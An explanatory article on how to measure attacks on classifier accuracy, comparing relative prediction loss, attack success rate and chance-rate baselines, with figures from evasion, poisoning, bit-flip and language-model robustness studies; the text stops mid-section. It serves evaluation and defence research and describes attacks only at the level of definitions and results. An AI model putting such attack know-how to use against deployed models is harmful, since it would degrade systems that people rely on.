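# Measuring Attacks on Classifier Accuracy: Relative Prediction Loss and Random-Guess Baselines

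## Attacks on classifier accuracy and why the score after the attack can mislead

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might sort photographs into ten kinds of object, or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Most current classifiers are machine-learning models. Developers collect many examples labelled with the correct class, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs mostly match the labels. The developers then evaluate the model on a test set, a collection of labelled examples that were not used in training. Accuracy is the share of the test set that the model classifies correctly.

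An attack on accuracy is a deliberate change that makes the model wrong more often. Judging one takes three quantities:

- Pristine accuracy (A0) is the share of test inputs the model classifies correctly before any attack. Many papers call it clean accuracy.
- Post-attack accuracy (A1) is the share it classifies correctly after the attack.
- The chance rate (c) is the accuracy, on the same test set, of a predictor that ignores the input. With ten equally common classes it is 10%, and with two it is 50%.

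People often summarize an attack by A1 alone, for example by reporting that the model fell to 12%. This is reasonable for judging how useful the model still is, but A1 is a poor measure of the attack's effect because it also depends on how accurate the model was before the attack and how easy it is to guess the right answer.

### What the attacker changes

The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates the training stage, when a model learns from labelled data, from the deployment stage, when it classifies new inputs. Attackers can target accuracy at either stage, but what they alter differs.

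An evasion attack changes a model's input but not the model itself. In the standard case, the attacker makes small changes to a photograph so that a person still recognises the object but the model gives the wrong class. The attack budget limits these changes, for instance by capping how much any pixel's value may change. The attacker normally computes a separate change for each photograph. NIST describes an exception called the universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to most images.

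A poisoning attack alters the training data so that training produces a worse model. Some poisoning attacks, which NIST calls "availability poisoning", degrade the model on all inputs. Others target a few chosen inputs and may barely change overall accuracy.

A bit-flip attack alters a finished model by changing individual bits in memory. Each parameter is stored as a short string of ones and zeros, so flipping one bit changes the parameter's value, sometimes by a lot. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes targeted attacks, which cause errors on specific inputs while preserving accuracy on the rest, from untargeted attacks, which lower overall accuracy as far as a few flips allow. Only untargeted attacks are meant to have a visible effect on A1.

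An evasion attacker makes a separate choice for every input, whereas poisoning and bit flips each produce one altered model that then serves all inputs. The evasion attacker can therefore skip inputs that the model already misclassifies. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attack only correctly classified inputs, so each success removes one correct answer and no wrong answer can become correct. An altered model, however, may correctly classify some inputs that the original got wrong, and A1 is then the net result of losses and gains.

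### Two models under the same attack

In an invented ten-class task, the test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each class, so guessing scores 10%. Model A classifies 900 images correctly and model B 500. Both models then undergo the same attack.

| Model | A0 | A1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 45 |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10 |

The attack raised A's errors from 100 to 550 and B's only from 500 to 600. B still looks worse hit when the models are ranked by A1, because 40% is less than 45%, but B was already a poor model before the attack. Someone who used A1 to find the more fragile model would pick B, although A is more fragile on these figures.

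Reporting the drop in percentage points, A0 − A1, is an improvement but still incomplete, because a weak model has fewer points to lose. Suppose a second, much stronger attack takes B from 50% to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. B's drop is 40 points, less than the 45 that A lost to the first attack, even though A still classifies almost half the images correctly. The drop therefore tends to make attacks look stronger on good models than on weak ones. Two possible corrections are to divide the drop by A0, which gives the relative prediction loss, and to allow for c.

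Real experiments have produced a result close to the invented case. Abumandour and colleagues attacked two image classifiers, ResNet8 with about 78,000 parameters and ResNet50 with 23.5 million, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the median result, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, or 82.7 points, and ResNet8's fell from 78.0% to 11.1%, or 66.9 points. Guessing scored 11.2% on those test images, so the attack left ResNet8 no better than guessing and ResNet50 2.2 points above it. ResNet50 had the larger drop mainly because its accuracy started 18 points higher.

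### Why models start from different places

A1 would rank the damage correctly if every model started at the same accuracy on the same test set. But starting accuracies vary a great deal, most of all in the comparisons researchers care about.

Defended models are the clearest case. The most studied defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. NIST notes that this defence usually lowers accuracy on clean data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compares nearly all of them with an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the defended models' accuracy on clean data was 3.5 points lower in the mildest of four settings and 17.5 points lower in the hardest. About half of these comparisons use a similar architecture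 rather than the same one, which is a real weakness, but the exact matches alone still show gaps of 4.0 to 14.0 points. So when a defended and an undefended model finish at the same A1, the attack has usually lowered the defended model's accuracy by less.

Compression can have a similar effect. Developers often quantize a model, storing its parameters with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In the bit-flip experiments of Abumandour and colleagues, ResNet18 scored 95.9% with 8-bit parameters, 82.4% with 6-bit and 81.7% with 4-bit. The low-bit versions also came from a separate training method, so the number of bits may not explain the whole gap. ResNet8 scored slightly better at 6 bits (80.0%) than at 8 (78.0%). Before an attack, a compressed model may be much less accurate than the original or about as accurate, and a reader who has only A1 cannot tell which.

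Size and dataset matter too. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024), in *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, give the pristine accuracy of three architectures on CIFAR-10 and on its harder relative CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes:

| Architecture | A0 on CIFAR-10 | A0 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.63% | 75.96% |
| VGG16 | 93.06% | 72.34% |
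| MobileNetV2 | 91.6% | 69.84% |

MobileNetV2, a small network for phones and similar devices, is 3 points less accurate than ResNet50 on the easier dataset and 6 points less accurate on the harder one. The dataset has a much bigger effect than the architecture. Even without an attack, each network's accuracy is 19 to 22 points lower on the harder dataset.

Comparing across datasets also changes c. Abumandour and colleagues attacked MobileNetV1 on Visual Wake Words, a two-class task of recognising whether a picture contains a person. Its median accuracy fell from 85.4% to 50.2%. Guessing scores 50% on that test set, so the attack removed practically all of the model's accuracy above guessing, even though 50.2% looks like a partial failure beside ResNet50's 13.4%.

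The averages in Bunzel show how far the readings can diverge. The leaderboard tests its models with AutoAttack, a standard battery of four evasion methods. In the main settings for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale.

| Test set | Defended models | Mean A0 | Mean A1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 34.05 |
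| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 34.49 |

The CIFAR-100 models did far worse than the CIFAR-10 models on A1, but the two groups lost almost the same number of points. The CIFAR-100 group lost slightly more than half of its original accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 group lost less than two fifths. The comparison therefore depends on the measure, even with the attack and the budget held fixed. These are averages over different sets of models, so they do not settle whether one dataset is inherently easier to attack.

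Models with low initial accuracy can still resist attacks well. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took three image collections, made copies of each at four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained separate models for each size. The models for small images typically had lower pristine accuracy but were harder to fool. For the most robust model at each size, an attacker had to distort the smallest images by roughly 6 to more than 20 times as much as the largest ones, measured by mean squared error, to succeed on 90% of inputs. At very small distortions, however, the models for large images could still be more accurate because they started with higher accuracy. A ranking by A1 can therefore reverse as the distortion budget grows, because it mostly reflects A0 at small budgets and starts to reflect resistance to the attack only at larger ones.

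### What researchers report

The minimum remedy is to publish A0 next to A1. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an influential guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to report the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy when not under attack. Their checklist puts this item under severe flaws, which could completely invalidate a claim of robustness.

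They wanted clean accuracy, A0, reported to show how much a defence harms performance on ordinary inputs, which is slightly different from the reason it matters for measuring attacks. A defence that badly damages this performance may not be worth having, and where attacks are improbable and errors under attack do little harm, even a small loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. For defences that refuse to classify suspicious inputs, they also wanted to see how many ordinary inputs such defences reject. Still, once A0 is published, anyone can calculate the drop in accuracy. Their guide covered evasion and explicitly excluded attackers who flip bits in a network's weights, so it set no reporting standard for them.

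Seven years later, the habit appears to have taken hold in evasion research. Bunzel describes the standard evaluation of a new defended model as two numbers, its clean accuracy and its accuracy under a standard attack. Bunzel complains that the accuracy of an undefended counterpart is almost always missing, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10. The reader can still calculate how much accuracy the defended model lost to the attack, since its A0 and A1 are both reported.

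Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues go a little further. They report the accuracy before the attack, the accuracy after it, and the attack success rate, which they define as the share of initially correct inputs that become wrong. They restrict the success rate to initially correct inputs precisely in order to keep the attack's effect apart from the errors the model makes anyway. Because their attacks touch no other inputs, the three numbers obey a simple identity:

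A1 = A0 × (1 − attack success rate)

If the attack on the invented model A was of this kind, it succeeded on 450 of the 900 initially correct images, or 50%, and 90% × 0.5 gives the 45% accuracy after the attack. For B, it succeeded on 100 of 500, or 20%, and 50% × 0.8 gives 40%. By this identity, A1 is the product of the model's original accuracy and its resistance to the attack, so a low value can come from either.

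These measures do not include the chance rate. Bit-flip researchers have more reason to use it, since some of them consider an attack complete when accuracy falls to that rate. Abumandour and colleagues count a run as successful once accuracy is at or below the chance rate, and they list that rate beside the original accuracy of each of their ten models. Ghavami and colleagues report accuracy before and after the attack and the number of percentage points lost.

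Bunzel does not combine the accuracy lost by adding a defence and the accuracy under attack into one score, arguing that any such score hides information. That seems right for someone choosing a defence, who has to weigh a certain loss against an uncertain benefit and may weigh them differently from someone else. Comparing how much an attack harmed two models with different starting accuracies is a narrower task, and it requires some arithmetic on A0 and A1.

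## Relative prediction loss: the share of accuracy an attack removes

Relative prediction loss is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy the model had before the attack:

relative prediction loss = (A0 − A1) / A0

In the invented ten-class task, the attack cut model A's accuracy from 90% to 45%, so A lost 45/90, or 50%, of its accuracy. Model B fell from 50% to 40% and lost 10/50, or 20%. The ratio therefore shows that A was hit harder, although ranking by A1 made B look worse hit. The much stronger attack on B cut its accuracy from 50% to 10%, a loss of 80%. The ratio ranks this attack above the one on A, while the drop in points ranked it below, at 40 points against 45.

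The two CIFAR-10 networks that Abumandour and colleagues attacked lost almost the same share of their accuracy. ResNet50 lost 82.7 of its 96.1 percentage points, or 86.1%, and ResNet8 lost 66.9 of its 78.0, or 85.8%.

Relative prediction loss is useful for comparing the share of accuracy an attack removes from models that started with different accuracies. It doesn't show how many errors the attack adds. A model that falls from 90% to 45% accuracy and one that falls from 40% to 20% both have a relative loss of 50%, but the attack adds 450 errors per thousand inputs in the first case and 200 in the second. The drop in percentage points is the better measure when every error matters.

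### Names for the same ratio

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, call this ratio the relative accuracy drop (RAD). Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024) adopted the name and formula in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*. Several studies of language models use "performance drop rate" (PDR), which *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced to compare nine language models on 13 datasets. It uses a ratio because the models and datasets have such different baselines that the absolute drop "may not provide a meaningful comparison". Other researchers report the share of accuracy that survives, A1/A0, as normalised adversarial accuracy. The relative loss is one minus that figure.

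"Relative prediction loss" is simply a description of the ratio. "Loss" here means lost accuracy, not the loss function that training minimises.

Phrases like "accuracy reduction" and "accuracy drop" are riskier because they can mean either the ratio or the drop in points, and readers can be sure which only by checking the formula. In their abstract, Hong and colleagues write of an "accuracy drop greater than 10%" and mean 10% of the original accuracy, which is 6 points for a model that starts at 60%.

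### Counting the parameters that one bit can ruin

Hong and colleagues studied how much damage a single flipped bit can do to an image classifier. They tested 19 classifiers, eight for MNIST (handwritten digits), six for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They flipped one bit at a time and computed the relative drop in accuracy. They counted a drop above 0.1 as serious damage and called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its 32 bits could cause such a drop.

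A relative threshold made sense here because the starting accuracies ranged from 56.52%, for the AlexNet network on ImageNet, to 99.05%, for one of the MNIST networks. A threshold of 0.1 is a drop of 5.7 points for AlexNet and 9.9 points for the MNIST network. With a fixed threshold of 10 points, a flip would have had to remove almost 18% of AlexNet's accuracy to count, so AlexNet would have seemed more robust only because it started out less accurate.

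In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. In the other, an MNIST network with a different activation function (the step that transforms each layer's output), 99% were vulnerable. Every model also had at least one parameter where a single flip could remove over 90% of the model's accuracy.

These shares are less exact for the large models. Hong and colleagues tested every bit only in the MNIST networks, because they estimated that fully testing one large ImageNet model would take about 942 days. For the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, they used a tenth of the test images and tried only some of the bits, and for ImageNet they also sampled 20,000 parameters per model. Skipping bits can only lower the count of vulnerable parameters, so it does not undermine the main finding that half of all parameters are vulnerable. The more important limit is that this finding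 applies to one number format rather than to neural networks in general. All 19 models stored their parameters as 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which one bit can change a value enormously. When the same researchers stored MNIST parameters at low precision, the vulnerable share fell from 50% to 1–2%.

The threshold also discards information, because a parameter that can remove 11% of the model's accuracy counts the same as one that can remove 90%. An appendix to the study shows how the share of parameters counted as vulnerable changes as the threshold rises from 0.1 to 1. For attacks meant to change the model's answer on one chosen image without anyone noticing, the researchers instead required a relative drop below 0.05.

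### Comparing compressed models

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ARBiBench*, divide by clean accuracy for a reason they state outright: they wanted to compare the robustness of models whose clean accuracies differed. They took an ordinary 32-bit ResNet18 and seven binarized versions of it. Binarization is an extreme form of compression that reduces the network's weights and internal signals to +1 or −1. They ran ten evasion attacks and averaged A1/A0 over related attacks to get a "robustness score", the average share of its accuracy that a model keeps. These are the scores for attackers who know the model's parameters:

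| Test set | 32-bit model | Seven binarized models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.16% | 6.08% to 20.77% |
| ImageNet | 14.22% | 27.09% to 50.54% |

On CIFAR-10 the 32-bit model kept the largest share of its accuracy, and on ImageNet it kept the smallest.

Dividing by A0 raises the scores of models with low clean accuracy, but this almost certainly did not cause the reversal for at least one attack, PGD, a standard method that improves its changes to the image step by step. Under PGD, the 32-bit model kept 2.46% of its ImageNet accuracy, while a binarized model called BNN kept 26.33%, more than ten times the share. Plain A1 would favour the 32-bit model only if BNN's clean accuracy were less than a tenth of the 32-bit model's.

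Zhao and colleagues call the normalised figure "accuracy" after defining it, which makes their tables easy to misread. The 32-bit model's 56.68% under one of the CIFAR-10 attacks is the share of A0 that remained after the attack, not A1. If A0 was 90%, the model classified about 51% of the attacked images correctly.

### The link to attack success rate

For untargeted attacks, the attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that become wrong. It equals relative prediction loss only when no initially wrong predictions become correct.

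Suppose the test set has N inputs. The attack turns L correct answers into wrong ones and G wrong answers into correct ones. The model had A0 × N correct answers before the attack and has A0 × N − L + G afterwards, so:

relative prediction loss = (L − G) / (A0 × N)

attack success rate = L / (A0 × N)

The success rate exceeds the relative loss by G / (A0 × N), so the two are equal only when G is zero, that is, when no wrong answer becomes right.

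Some researchers make G zero by design. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do this by attacking only inputs the model initially classified correctly, so their identity linking A1 to the success rate rearranges to success rate = (A0 − A1) / A0. In *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) write the relation as success rate = 1 − A1/A0, which holds because their accuracy under attack counts only questions the model originally answered correctly.

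Bit flips and poisoning give no such guarantee, because the altered model makes a new prediction for every input. For example, suppose a model has A0 = 60% on a test set of 1,000 inputs in four equally common classes, so c = 25%. An attack damages the model so badly that it guesses at random, independently of the input.

| Before the attack | Inputs | Correct afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
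| Correct | 600 | 150 | 450 |
| Wrong | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

The attack success rate is 450/600, or 75%. The relative loss is (450 − 100)/600, or 58%. Both figures are valid, but the success rate better shows how many correct answers the attack turned wrong, while the relative loss measures the net effect on accuracy, which offsets those errors with the attacked model's 100 lucky guesses.

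The gap depends on the model's accuracy before the attack, A0. The same drop to random guessing would have given a relative loss of 72% if A0 had been 90%, and 37.5% if A0 had been 40%. The success rate would have been 75% in both cases. The highest relative loss that guessing can produce therefore depends on both A0 and the chance rate.

Evasion attacks can also turn wrong answers into right ones if the attacker does not choose a separate change for each input. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) adds the same audio disturbance to every clip to attack models that answer questions about videos. This may correct some answers that were originally wrong. The paper's success rate counts only originally correct answers, and its strongest attack reached 96.03% on a set of multiple-choice questions. A reader cannot calculate A1 from that rate, even with A0, because the paper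 does not report how many wrong answers became right.

"Success rate" also has no fixed meaning. *Bit-Flip Fault Attack* (2025), a study of networks that classify graph data, defines it as the share of all test samples whose predicted label changes. If an attack moved 200 of 1,000 predictions from one wrong class to another, this definition would give a success rate of 20% with no loss of accuracy. Hong and colleagues use the term for the chance that a single bit flip causes serious damage, which is 42.1% for one of their ImageNet models. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) lists clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, success rate and performance drop rate as separate measures, which is sensible given how much definitions vary.

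### Negative values

If more answers improve than deteriorate, G is larger than L and the relative loss is negative. *J&H* (2025), a benchmark that adds text to legal questions, contains several such results. When the added text consisted of correct legal provisions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 0.671 to 0.798, a drop rate of −18.93%. All five models in that test improved, as expected, since correct provisions are more likely to help a model than to mislead it.

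Negative values are awkward mainly because they have no lower limit, whereas positive values cannot exceed 100%. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a fall from 0.8 to 0.1, which gives 87.5%, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8, which gives −700%. One such rise would cancel eight such falls in an average. The ratio is also undefined when the original score is zero and the new one is not.

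That criticism concerns harmless changes to the wording of a question, which may raise or lower scores, and scores for single examples, where the original score is often zero. It is weaker for an attack measured over a whole test set, but it is still a good reason not to average relative losses across strong and very weak models.

### Both accuracies must cover the same items

The derivation assumed that A0 and A1 are measured on the same N inputs. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) builds this into its drop rate, which is one minus the ratio of correct answers after the perturbation to correct answers before it, counted over the same samples. A study that reports the two accuracies separately can easily violate this assumption.

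Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, give figures for both the mismatched and the matched calculation. They test typed decision models, language models that return a decision, such as one option from a list, instead of text. Their benchmark has 862 questions and 5,586 altered versions of them, which they produced with twelve attack methods. For Jev, the best-known of these models, they report the following:

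| Items covered | A0 | A1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different items | 92.9% | 53.8% | 42.1% |
| Same items | 99.3% | 53.9% | 45.7% |

The A0 of 92.9% covers all 862 questions, including those that Jev gets wrong without any attack. The A1 of 53.8% leaves out altered versions of the questions that Jev failed before the attack, so it mostly excludes Jev's ordinary mistakes. This difference makes the attack look weaker than it was. When Hu and colleagues measure both accuracies on the same altered versions and their originals, the relative loss rises by 3.6 points.

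The matched figure is also close to the researchers' attack success rate of 46.3%, as expected when Jev answers almost every item correctly before the attack. The two differ slightly because the researchers put each item to Jev three times and counted an attack as successful if at least two of the three answers were wrong, whereas the accuracies are averages over all the answers.

Measuring A0 and A1 on different images can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Hong and colleagues list the undamaged AlexNet's accuracy as 56.52% on the full ImageNet test and 51.12% on the sample of images they used to measure damage. Taking A0 from the full test and A1 from the sample would suggest that the undamaged network had lost 9.6% of its accuracy, almost enough to count as serious damage.

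### A useless model with a perfect score

Hu and colleagues also sent the attacks they had found against Jev to eight openly available models. Five of them show the range of results:

| Model | A0 | A1 | Relative loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StartLux Instant | 90.4% | 55.8% | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| Decider-4B | 86.1% | 43.1% | 49.9% | 51.0% |
| jevhome-ettin-1b | 64.7% | 32.6% | 49.6% | 51.7% |
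| CLM | 51.3% | 37.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| jevhome-E | 48.5% | 36.1% | 25.6% | 34.0% |

The two least accurate models, CLM and jevhome-E, have the lowest relative losses of all eight. Part of the reason may be that a model that starts with more wrong answers has more that can turn right, as described in the derivation. The gap between success rate and relative loss is about 1 point for the two most accurate models here and 7 to 8 points for the two least accurate, although differences in the items behind each figure may contribute. Wrong answers turning right cannot be the whole reason for the low relative losses, because CLM and jevhome-E also have the lowest success rates. Hu and colleagues note that these two models do not follow instructions, so attacks that plant a command work less well on them. Low accuracy also does not guarantee a low relative loss, as jevhome-ettin-1b shows.

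The extreme case is a constant predictor, which gives every input the same class. On a balanced ten-class test, its A0 is 10%. An evasion attack changes the inputs but not the model's answer, so A1 is also 10% and the relative loss is zero. By this measure, the constant predictor is perfectly robust. The attack success rate has the same defect, since none of the initially correct answers becomes wrong. Even a bit flip that switched the model's constant answer from "cat" to "dog" would leave its accuracy on a balanced test at 10%.

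*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes in a footnote that a constant classifier is robust but not accurate. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a classifier that always outputs 1 as robust but useless, and concludes that a good classifier has to be both robust and precise.

A milder version of the constant predictor's problem can affect real defences. The attack on the hypothetical model A spoiled 450 of its 900 correct answers. Suppose a developer retrains A, and the new version gets those 450 images wrong even without an attack but keeps the other 450 correct under attack. A0 falls from 90% to 45%, while A1 stays at 45%. The relative loss therefore drops from 50% to zero, even though the new model doesn't correctly classify any attacked image that the old one got wrong.

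The usual reply is that the ratio should always be read beside A0, which is correct as far as it goes. Since A1 = A0 × (1 − relative loss), the two numbers together contain the same information as A0 and A1. Readers can then see that the constant predictor has no loss but only 10% accuracy, and that the retrained model A has half its former clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues already ask for clean accuracy in every evaluation of a defence, so researchers who follow their guide already report A0. Including A0 also changes how the open models compare, because Decider-4B lost a much larger share of its accuracy than CLM but still scored 6 points higher under attack.

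The reply is weaker when the ratio is used in a ranking or an average. Zhao and colleagues put their robustness scores in the main tables and the clean accuracies in an appendix. A constant predictor would rank first in those tables with 100%, and a reader would have to turn to the appendix to see why.

A0 is also hard to interpret by itself. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on a balanced two-class test, but it is fifty times the chance rate on a balanced test with a hundred classes. A reader needs to know the accuracy of random guessing on the same test set to tell how much of a model's accuracy an attack could have removed.

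## Finding the chance rate of a dataset

"Random guessing" has several meanings, and on many test sets they give different chance rates. Three versions are common, and in all of them the predictor ignores the input. Suppose a test set has k classes and class i makes up a share p_i of it:

- Uniform guessing names every class equally often. Its expected accuracy is 1/k, whatever the class shares.
- Proportional guessing names each class as often as it occurs. It names class i with probability p_i, and that guess is right with probability p_i, so its expected accuracy is the sum of p_i² over all classes.
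- Commonest-class guessing names the largest class every time. Its accuracy is the largest p_i.

On a balanced test set the three agree. With ten equal classes they give 1/10, 10 × 0.1² and 0.1, which are all 10%. They differ when the classes are unequal, for example when 90% of the emails in a test set are ordinary and 10% are spam:

| Way of guessing | Calculation | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2 | 50% |
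| Proportional | 0.9² + 0.1² | 82% |
| Commonest class | larger of 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% |

The same formula gives the expected accuracy of all three. If a predictor names class i with probability q_i regardless of the input, its expected accuracy is p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 + … + p_kq_k. This is a weighted average of the class shares, so it lies between the smallest and largest shares. A spam filter that ignores the emails could therefore have an expected accuracy anywhere from 10% to 90% on this test.

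Researchers use all three versions, so two papers can correctly report different chance rates for the same data. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, call uniform guessing the standard random baseline. *scMEDAL for the interpretable analysis of single-cell transcriptomics data* (2024), which classifies cells by type, uses proportional guessing because some cell types are much more common than others. In R, caret's *confusionMatrix* function compares accuracy with the largest class share, reported as the "no information rate". In Python, scikit-learn's *DummyClassifier* supports all three.

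The rate of the most common class is usually the safest choice of c for judging an attack, because no method that ignores the input has a higher expected accuracy. Suppose an attack lowers a spam filter's accuracy from 98% to 88% on the test above. The filter is now less accurate than one that lets every email through, which would score 90%, but it would still look useful compared with 50%. Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, make the same point about attacks that infer private facts about people. If 80% of people have the same value for an attribute, always guessing that value is right 80% of the time without any attack.

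A score clearly above the rate of the most common class shows that the model still uses its input, but a model that scores lower may still be using it. For example, out of 1,000 emails, the 88% filter might catch all 100 spam messages and wrongly block 120 of the 900 ordinary ones. It would still separate spam from ordinary email, even though it makes 120 mistakes and a filter that lets everything through makes only 100.

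### Chance rates of common test sets

| Test set | Chance rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one guess per image | 0.1% | 1,000 equal classes |
| ImageNet, five guesses per image | 0.5% | 5/1,000 |
| Four-option questions | 25% | 1/4, if correct answers are evenly spread over the options |
| Visual Wake Words | 50% | two equal classes |
| CIFAR-10, full test set | 10% | ten equal classes |
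| CIFAR-10, one sample of 1,000 images | 11.2% | share of the commonest class |

The last figure comes from Abumandour and colleagues, who drew their test images at random instead of taking 100 from each class. The most common class in their sample had 112 images. An excess of 12 is normal, since the number of images per class has a standard deviation of about 9 in such samples. The chance rate therefore depends on the images used, and the published rate for the full dataset may not apply to a sample. On Speech Commands, a collection of short spoken words, Abumandour and colleagues report 9.6% for their sample. *DeepHammer* (2020), an earlier bit-flip study, reports 8.33% for the same collection, the rate for guessing uniformly among twelve classes.

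It is debatable whether 11.2% counts as "random" guessing. CIFAR-10's training images are evenly divided among the classes, so nobody could have used them to predict which class would be most common in the sample. Someone who picked one class in advance would expect to score 10%. The 11.2% is better understood as the highest accuracy a constant predictor could get on those images.

Some ImageNet studies report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. Ordinary accuracy is then called top-1. With k equally common classes, the top-5 chance rate is 5/k, and with unequal classes it is the combined share of the five largest. On CIFAR-10, random guessing gives 10% top-1 accuracy but 50% top-5 accuracy, so a model with 50% top-5 accuracy is doing no better than chance.

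If option C is correct in 30% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test, always choosing C scores 30%, while uniform guessing scores 25% on average. If the number of options varies between questions, the expected score from uniform guessing is the average, across questions, of one divided by the number of options. For example, uniform guessing scores 37.5% on average on a test with equal numbers of two-option and four-option questions.

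Open-ended questions, where the model writes its own answer, usually have a chance rate near zero because there is no short list to guess from. The rate is higher when the same answer is correct for many questions. For example, if "yes" is correct for 15% of the questions, a model that always writes "yes" scores 15%.

### What a ruined model predicts

Networks ruined by an attack often give nearly every input the same class. *DeepHammer* reports this behaviour and calls the favoured class the "winner-group". In one of its CIFAR-10 tests, the attacked network put 99.63% of the images in a single class. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes a successfully attacked network as a "random output generator", which suggests instead that the network scatters its answers over all the classes.

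A ruined model is therefore often close to a constant predictor, and its accuracy is roughly the share of test examples in the class it predicts. On the email test, a filter that labels everything ordinary scores 90% and one that labels everything spam scores 10%, both without using the emails' content. The second filter scores 40 points below the uniform rate of 50%, but this does not mean that the attack on it was stronger.

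*DeepHammer* lists the accuracy of twelve attacked networks beside the uniform chance rate:

| Test set | Networks | Uniform rate | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 10.00% | 10.27% to 10.92% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 0.10% | 0.16% to 0.19% |
| Speech Commands | 2 | 8.33% | 3.25% and 3.43% |

The Fashion-MNIST result is exactly what a constant predictor would score, and the CIFAR-10 networks did slightly better. The researchers attribute the excess to variations in the test data, but this is doubtful, because CIFAR-10's full test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class, so a constant predictor scores exactly 10% on it. More likely, the networks still classified a few images correctly. An accuracy of 10.92% is 92 more correct images than a constant predictor would get.

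The Speech Commands networks scored less than half the uniform rate. A network would score this low if it put nearly every recording into one of the rarer classes. It could also do so if it still responded to the sound but in a way that led it away from the correct answer. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing how often the network predicts each class with that class's share of the recordings would help.

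Accuracy slightly below chance is unsurprising when the chance rate c is the frequency of the most common class. In the experiments of Abumandour and colleagues, ResNet18's median accuracy after the attack was 10.1%, against a chance rate of 11.2%. A network that always predicts the same class will score below c if that class is not the most common one. This is a good reason to count an attack as complete when accuracy is at or below c. If the threshold were the uniform rate of 10%, an attack that made a network assign every image to the most common class would count as a failure, because the network would still score 11.2%.

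### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy avoids the problem that a ruined model's score depends on which class it happens to predict. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines it as the average, across classes, of the share of each class's examples that the model classifies correctly. Every class has equal weight, however many examples it has.

A constant predictor gets 100% on one class and 0% on the others, so its balanced accuracy is always 1/k. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) gives the example of a test with 95% negative and 5% positive cases. Always answering "negative" scores 95% on ordinary accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy. Both useless spam filters also score 50%. The filter that catches all the spam but blocks 120 of the 900 ordinary emails gets 100% on spam and 86.7% on ordinary emails, so its balanced accuracy is 93.3%.

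The result holds for any predictor that ignores its input. If the predictor names class i with probability q_i, its expected accuracy on that class is q_i. The q_i add up to 1, so their average over the k classes is 1/k. The three versions of guessing therefore have the same chance rate.

Balanced accuracy requires results for each class, so a reader cannot calculate it from A0 and A1. It is also less precise when some classes are small. For a filter that guesses uniformly on the 1,000 emails, the standard error (the typical size of the random variation) is 1.6 points for ordinary accuracy and 2.6 for balanced accuracy, mainly because half of the balanced score depends on only 100 spam messages. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020), a tutorial on performance measures, notes that the uncertainty is also harder to calculate, since each class has its own distribution and a small class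 may have too few examples for the usual approximation.

If 90% of real emails are ordinary, plain accuracy shows how often the spam filter will be right in use, while balanced accuracy gives the rare spam messages much more weight. Balanced accuracy is therefore better for checking whether the model still distinguishes the classes, but worse for estimating how many mistakes users will see.

### Deciding whether a model has reached chance

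Accuracy on a finite test set is partly luck, so a model's score will rarely equal the chance rate exactly even if its answers are unrelated to the images. For a predictor that is right with probability c on each of n independent inputs, the standard error of its accuracy is:

standard error = √(c × (1 − c) / n)

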